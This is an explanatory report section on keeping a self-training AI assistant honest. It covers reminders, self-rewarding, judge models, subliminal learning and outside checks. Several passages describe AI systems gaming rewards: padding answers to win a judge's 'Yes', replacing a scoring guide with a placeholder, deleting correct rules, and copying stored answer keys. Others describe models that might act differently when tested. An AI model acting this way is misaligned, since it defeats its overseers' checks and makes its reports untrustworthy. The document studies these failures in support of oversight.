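Suppose 80% of the health assistant's answers to mistaken patients are honest, or odds of 4 to 1. The reminder multiplies these odds by 4. Patients dislike being corrected, so their reactions divide the odds by 3 in each round. Assume that both effects stay constant and that training reproduces the selected answers perfectly under whatever prompt the examples contain. The table shows the share of honest answers that patients would see.

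| Rounds of training | No reminder | Reminder shown to the model and left in the examples | Reminder shown to the model but removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 57% | 84% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | 37% | 97% |
| 5 | 2% | 6% | 99% |

If the reminder stays in the examples, it helps only once. User feedback then reduces the honesty the model shows with the reminder, and nothing restores it. If the program removes the reminder from the examples, each round trains its effect into the weights, and the next round can add it again. Removal works only while the reminder raises honesty more than user feedback lowers it. If feedback divided the odds of honesty by 5 instead of 3, honesty would fall to 63% after ten rounds even with removal.

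The reminder's effect would probably change over successive rounds of training. Tan and colleagues trained a model to use Spanish when its prompt said "You are Bob" and capitals when it said "You are Alice". They then used these prompts as instructions in a second round of training on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" limited the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction would, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A prompt's effect therefore depends on what earlier training has taught the model to associate with it. Even if developers kept the wording of the honesty reminder the same for ten rounds, the model could come to interpret "honest" as "sincere in tone".

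If the model is allowed to edit the reminder, the wording can change too. A model that has learned from thousands of complaints might change the reminder to "be honest but gentle", and a later version might shorten that to "be gentle". In Stroganov's experiment, models often dropped value words when rewriting their own prompts, even without user complaints.

A fixed reminder has the opposite weakness, because it stays the same whatever goes wrong. The 87% result suggests that up-to-date, specific reminders work much better than general ones. But in that study, a separate model wrote the specific reminders using judges' scores and a target that stayed fixed throughout each conversation. If the health assistant chose its own target in every round, the target could drift along with its behaviour.

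Repeated reminders can also push too far. "Be honest even when the user dislikes it" doesn't define when the model is honest enough. If users stopped objecting, each round of distillation would keep pushing in the same direction, and the assistant might start contradicting patients who were right or adding unnecessary warnings. The instructions in the ADHD study corrected symptoms that were too strong as well as too weak. The health assistant could likewise be reminded to correct patients when they are wrong and agree when they are right.

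### An experiment that would test this

No published experiment appears to have tested reminders over repeated rounds of training on data the model wrote itself. The conversation studies didn't change the model's weights, and the training studies didn't have the updated model write the next set of data.

A direct test could start with a chat model that reliably corrects mistaken users. Simulated users would ask medical questions, and a frozen model would choose their reactions, with a known dislike of being corrected. The researchers would run ten rounds of continual updates in each of five versions:

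- no reminder;
- an irrelevant text of the same length in place of the reminder;
- a fixed reminder while the model answers and writes data, removed before training;
- the same reminder, left in the training examples;
- a reminder that the model may rewrite each round, removed before training.

After every round, the researchers would test the model with the original reminder, without it, with a paraphrase, and with an instruction that meant the opposite. The test questions would include users who were right and users who were wrong, so a model that had merely learned to disagree wouldn't pass. Each version would need several runs, because small differences in training data can change how a trait develops.

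If the model stayed honest only when the reminder was present, its honesty would have come to depend on the prompt. If the scores with and without the reminder both fell and converged, the reminder would have stopped working. The best result for the optimists would be a model that stayed honest without the reminder and still agreed with users who were right. The researchers could then gradually increase how much the simulated users disliked corrections, to find when the reminder was no longer enough to keep the model honest.

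## Whether self-checking can replace outside checks

A self-training loop is cheapest to run if the model also judges its own work, because nobody has to label examples, keep an old model running or read conversations. Optimists and pessimists disagree most about whether this would be safe. The strongest argument for self-checking is a mathematical proof.

### A proof that self-rewarding settles down

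*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a loop in which the model's reward for an answer depends only on how probable it already finds that answer:

reward = log P(answer | question)

In each round, the model writes pairs of answers, and a DPO-style update favours the more probable answer in each pair. If the penalty strength β is 1 and the round reaches its optimum, the update squares the odds between any two answers.

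Suppose the health assistant gives the kidney warning in 60% of its answers and only the dose in the rest. The odds of a warning are 1.5 to 1, and squaring them in each of three rounds raises the share of warnings to 69%, 84% and 96%. If the assistant starts at 40%, the same rounds lower the share to 31%, 16% and 4%. In both cases, the answer that was more common at the start becomes more common with each round.

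The theorem makes this general. Call the most probable answer to a question the model's favourite. After T rounds with n examples each, the favourite may still have a probability of only 1 − δ or less on some questions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such questions is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × ( 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) )

- κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite.
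- c is the lowest probability that any favourite has in any round.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival.

The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the paper concludes that repetition overcomes a poor start. A single round can't do this reliably, because in the worst case it fails on a share of questions that grows with √(κ₀/n).

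The proof assumes that training can reach the best model under its objective and that c and γ stay above zero throughout. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The part of the bound that shrinks is therefore never larger than the part that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very unsure about even one kind of question, the bound stays high however long the loop runs.

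The bigger limitation for values is that the theorem guarantees only that the model will be confident in its own favourite answer. It doesn't refer to a correct answer or a developers' standard, and the paper acknowledges that the early rounds don't aim at any external preference. A training loop could satisfy the theorem and still give every kidney patient a bare dose.

Self-rewarding could still help a model that is already good. An assistant that gives the warning 90% of the time would reach 99% after one round. But user feedback may push the other way. If patients' reactions also divide the odds of a warning by 3 in each round,

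new odds = (old odds)² / 3

In this simplified loop, the odds of a warning then grow if they start above 3 and shrink if they start below 3. An assistant that starts with warnings in 80% of its answers would reach 97% after three rounds, as the optimists would expect, while one that starts at 70% would fall to 29%, as the pessimists would expect.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

A model can also judge its answers by reading them. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on school maths problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on known answers.

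The researchers then kept training far beyond that point. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write text that made a "Yes" more likely even when the solution was wrong. For example, it repeated its final answer many times or declared that no other conclusion was logical.

Using other judges didn't solve the problem. In a shorter comparison, a frozen copy of the model worked about as well as the changing one, and accuracy began to fall under two frozen judges from other developers. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother, but training still collapsed in the same way.

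Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems. When they did so for 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor what the judge counts as correct. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it means a confident "No" lowers the reward sharply. For example, a correct solution might get a "Yes" with probability 0.90, while a wrong solution padded with stock phrases might get 0.95 if the judge doesn't have the answer and 0.001 if it does.

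| Problems with a known answer | Average reward, correct solution | Average reward, padded wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.105 | −0.051 |
| 1% | −0.105 | −0.120 |
| 10% | −0.105 | −0.737 |

With these figures, checking 1% of problems is just enough to make correct solutions score higher on average. The known answer appears only in the judge's prompt, so the model can't tell which problems are checked and give correct solutions only to those.

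For the health assistant, a pharmacist could write down what an adequate answer must contain for a small share of patients' questions. Nobody has tested whether 1% would be enough in this case. Judging whether a warning is adequate is harder than comparing two numbers, so the judge might penalise bad answers less.

### How the scoring itself can go wrong

A self-improvement loop can also go wrong because of faults outside the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven failures from several months of running self-improving agents, mostly for legal and contract work. One model rewrote the agents' prompts, and automated scores determined which versions to keep. The failures came from biased judges, faulty software, wrong labels and agents that gamed the score.

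In one case, the optimising model replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell, and the system promoted a broken prompt that only a human audit caught.

In another case, a data error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, which contradicted the label, so the optimising model deleted the agent's tax rules. An external check can therefore also do damage if its labels are wrong.

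Some agents found stored answer keys and copied them, so their perfect scores greatly overstated their ability. One test case exposed the copying because its expected answer was nonsensical, and no agent would have given it without copying the key. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an alarm. Mechanical checks can also overrule the judge's approval, and no model may both propose a change and apply it.

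Rewriting the judge model's instructions four times brought no overall improvement. Asking it to give reasons before its score worked better. Its scores then exactly matched the reference ratings for 52% of code repositories, up from 43%, although another model had supplied most of those ratings. These results come from one practitioner's account of small tests, which changed the model's prompts rather than its weights.

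### Why a model misses its own mistakes

A model can usually find some of its mistakes by rechecking its work. Suppose 10 of every 100 training examples that the health assistant writes contain an error. Five are slips, such as a mistyped dose, and five come from a false belief that occasional ibuprofen can't harm damaged kidneys. On a second reading, the assistant catches four of the slips. It catches none of the errors that come from the false belief, because it still holds that belief.

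Six errors remain after self-checking, and five of them reinforce the same false belief. Another self-check might remove the sixth, but it would leave those five because the model shares the belief. The data now contain fewer errors, but the errors are more one-sided. A judge from another developer helps only if it doesn't share the belief, and the failure of the four-model panel suggests that different models can share weaknesses.

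A biased judge can still help detect change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a judge's constant biases cancel when it compares a model before and after training. Suppose a frozen judge overlooks a fifth of all missing warnings. If the true rate of missing warnings doubles from 10% to 20%, the judge reports a rise from 8% to 16%, and the developers can still see the problem. They would miss it only if the judge overlooked all of the new cases.

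If the judge's verdict is also the reward, training will steer the model towards the judge's blind spots. A frozen judge may therefore be good enough to monitor a loop but not to train the model.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

People outside the loop could instead read the training examples. They would notice a batch full of bare doses, but some traits can pass through data that show no sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

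1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers.
3. Filter out anything that refers to owls.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same original model, the student, on what remains.

The student often comes to prefer owls too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), one of several papers on how to prevent this, cites work in which hidden traits survived paraphrasing of the data and even text that contradicted them.

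Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains the effect. If teacher and student share the same starting weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small difference between their weights and J the matrix that describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The outputs then differ by JΔ, and a training step that reduces this difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The part of that movement along Δ has the sign of

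Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher. The choice of text affects how far the student moves but not the sign. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trait will become visible in the student's answers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student models must have in common for subliminal learning to occur. They used small models and number sequences, and counted the students that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control student did.

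| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, but it is far stronger within the same model. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had begun a sequence with each number. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A reviewer would be unlikely to detect a preference for elephants from number frequencies.

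Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with this kind of training, and argues that the student mainly learns a simple shift in its internal activity. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all the weights.

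The teacher and student in a self-training loop are versions of the same model, so they always share a starting point. When each update restarts from the original model, the latest model teaches a fresh copy of the original. A habit could return in that copy even if a filter had removed every visible trace of it from the training data. This limits how much restarting can protect a model.

With continual updates, the student starts out identical to the teacher. If the model trains on an unselected sample of its own answers, Δ is zero and training doesn't push it in any direction on average. But if the model writes its examples with a complaint in its context and then trains on them without the complaint, the complaint makes it a slightly different teacher, as the owl instruction did. Angry complaints might then change the model's manner through answers that look ordinary. Nobody appears to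 have tested this, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning focuses on a single round of training.

Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. The trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time, while the effects of the tasks vary. Their estimate is

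trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average weight change

where S describes how the weight changes vary between datasets, so S⁻¹ plays down directions that vary a lot. Exaggerating the resulting direction made the models mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always produces some direction, though, so someone still has to decide whether it is a trait or a skill. It also requires several training runs, and the published tests covered only animal preferences.

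### What outside checks catch and cost

Developers therefore need to check the trained model as well as its data. They have several ways to do this or to limit the damage, but each has gaps.

| Outside check | What it can catch or undo | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen earlier model | Gradual movement away from release | Faults the model already had | Running a second model; resisting good changes |
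| Restart from the original weights | Changes that have built up in the weights | Anything the data carry forward | Retraining on everything worth keeping |
| Replayed older data | Forgetting | Behaviour unlike the replayed examples | Less training on new material |
| Held-out tests | Changes in the behaviour they cover | Untested behaviour; models that act differently in tests | Many questions in every round |
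| Human review | Failures nobody thought to test for | Rare or hidden changes | Slow, expensive expert work |

A frozen model can be used to judge answers, limit how far training changes the model, or keep chosen internal features from changing. The penalty that preserved refusals worked in the last of these ways. Restarting stopped most of the growth that continual DPO had caused. Neither using a frozen model nor restarting gives the model a better standard than it had at release.

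#### Replaying older data

A frozen copy of the model can also write the older data. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on medical exam questions mixed with questions and answers that a frozen copy had written before the update. The copy's questions and answers covered four kinds of task, including school maths and general knowledge. The researchers then tested the models on four other kinds of task and recorded how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

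The 4-billion-parameter model kept 96.0% of its correct answers with all four kinds of replay, compared with 93.0% for the better of two versions that used only two kinds. For the smallest model, the figures were 88.7% and 84.3%. When the model learned a different new task, accuracy on the tasks outside the replay fell by 4.3 points without replay and rose by 1.1 points with it.

Average scores hid some of the forgetting. In one set of runs, 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the average barely moved. A health assistant could lose its warnings for kidney patients and gain unrelated ones for pregnant patients without its overall score changing. To detect such losses, developers would need to compare answers question by question.

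Replay also displaces other training examples. When it replaced 59 of 256, the gain on medical questions fell from 1.2 points to 0.5, while the worst loss on other tasks shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7. Letting the model choose which two kinds of task to replay helped the 4-billion-parameter model but not the smaller ones.

The frozen copy is an external check, despite the paper's title. Over many rounds, the developers' choice of which version to freeze matters. If they freeze the latest version each time and every round keeps 96% of the correct answers, only 66% remain after ten rounds, assuming the model never regains any. If the release version writes all the replay data, every round trains the model on the same original answers. Cho and colleagues tested skills, not values, and their only trial with two successive updates was a single run with mixed results.

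#### Testing for drift

*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote talk on models that never stop changing, warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. In a self-training loop, developers would also need to know how large a change must be for their tests to detect it.

Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same model on a set of tests and found that they typically differed by about three points through chance alone. The tests included 30 questions about self-interest, each worded in six ways. One of these questions might be whether the model would take more access than its task needs.

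A drift must be at least 2.8 standard errors for such a test to detect it 80% of the time. For self-interest, this threshold was about three points in a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the threshold takes four times as many questions. If a model lost one point per round at Cursor's pace, a test that can detect a five-point drift would probably miss the loss for about a day.

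Kaplan also fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When 75% of the advice was harmful, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasoned before answering showed almost no drift on self-interest compared with a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning turned off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have approved a model that behaved much worse whenever an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

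Judge models rated the questions as very test-like, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could still pass. Kaplan found no sign of this but couldn't rule it out. Tests can also leave out the behaviour that matters. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour.

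Developers also have to keep the test scores out of the training process. If they always keep the version that scores best, this selection can fit the model to the test's quirks.

#### Human review

People can notice problems that no test covers, as the auditor did with the broken scoring guide. But a reviewer who reads training examples at random must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000, and must then recognise it. A pharmacist would do better to review answers that changed between versions, especially those that lost a warning.

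### Repairing behaviour with outside tests

Outside tests can also guide repairs to a model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that designed training methods and data to fix ten failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The agents tested their methods on safety benchmarks and used the results to revise them.

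Anthropic, whose model Claude did this work, reports that the agents reduced all ten failures without degrading the models' capabilities. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for methods from human researchers.

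The agents had an advantage in that comparison because they could learn from repeated tests, while the 28 human researchers had one attempt of up to eight hours to propose a method. The test feedback may therefore explain part of the difference. Still, giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't need much guidance once they had a score to improve.

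This supports the optimists' view that models can write data that improve behaviour. But Claude was correcting other models and had measures it hadn't invented. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog post on the same study, that public benchmarks could already measure many of these failures. No such benchmark exists for a health assistant that gradually narrows its use of "serious risk".

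*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that because much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that they and their human reviewers both miss. The developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. This could happen even if no model was trying to deceive them.

### No human in each round

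A loop can run without people in each round and still have outside checks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fixes safety failures with minimal human intervention, but separate safety evaluations measure whether it succeeds. In the maths experiment, people didn't have to judge new solutions because the correct answers already existed. A frozen copy that writes replay data also needs no human labour in each round.

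The health assistant's developers could set up a loop in the same way. Before release, pharmacists would write test questions and specify what adequate answers must contain. After each update, a frozen judge would score the new version, and software would restore the last acceptable version if any important group of scores fell too far below its level at release. The assistant could still check its own examples for mistakes, but it couldn't edit the questions, the judge or the rule for restoring an earlier version.

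People would still have to decide when the test should change. If a new trial showed that ibuprofen was safe to take with lisinopril, an assistant that correctly dropped its warning would fail the old test, and the software would restore the outdated version. The assistant could report the conflict and cite the trial. But if it could also rewrite the test, the test would no longer be an external check, because an assistant that had drifted might rewrite it too.
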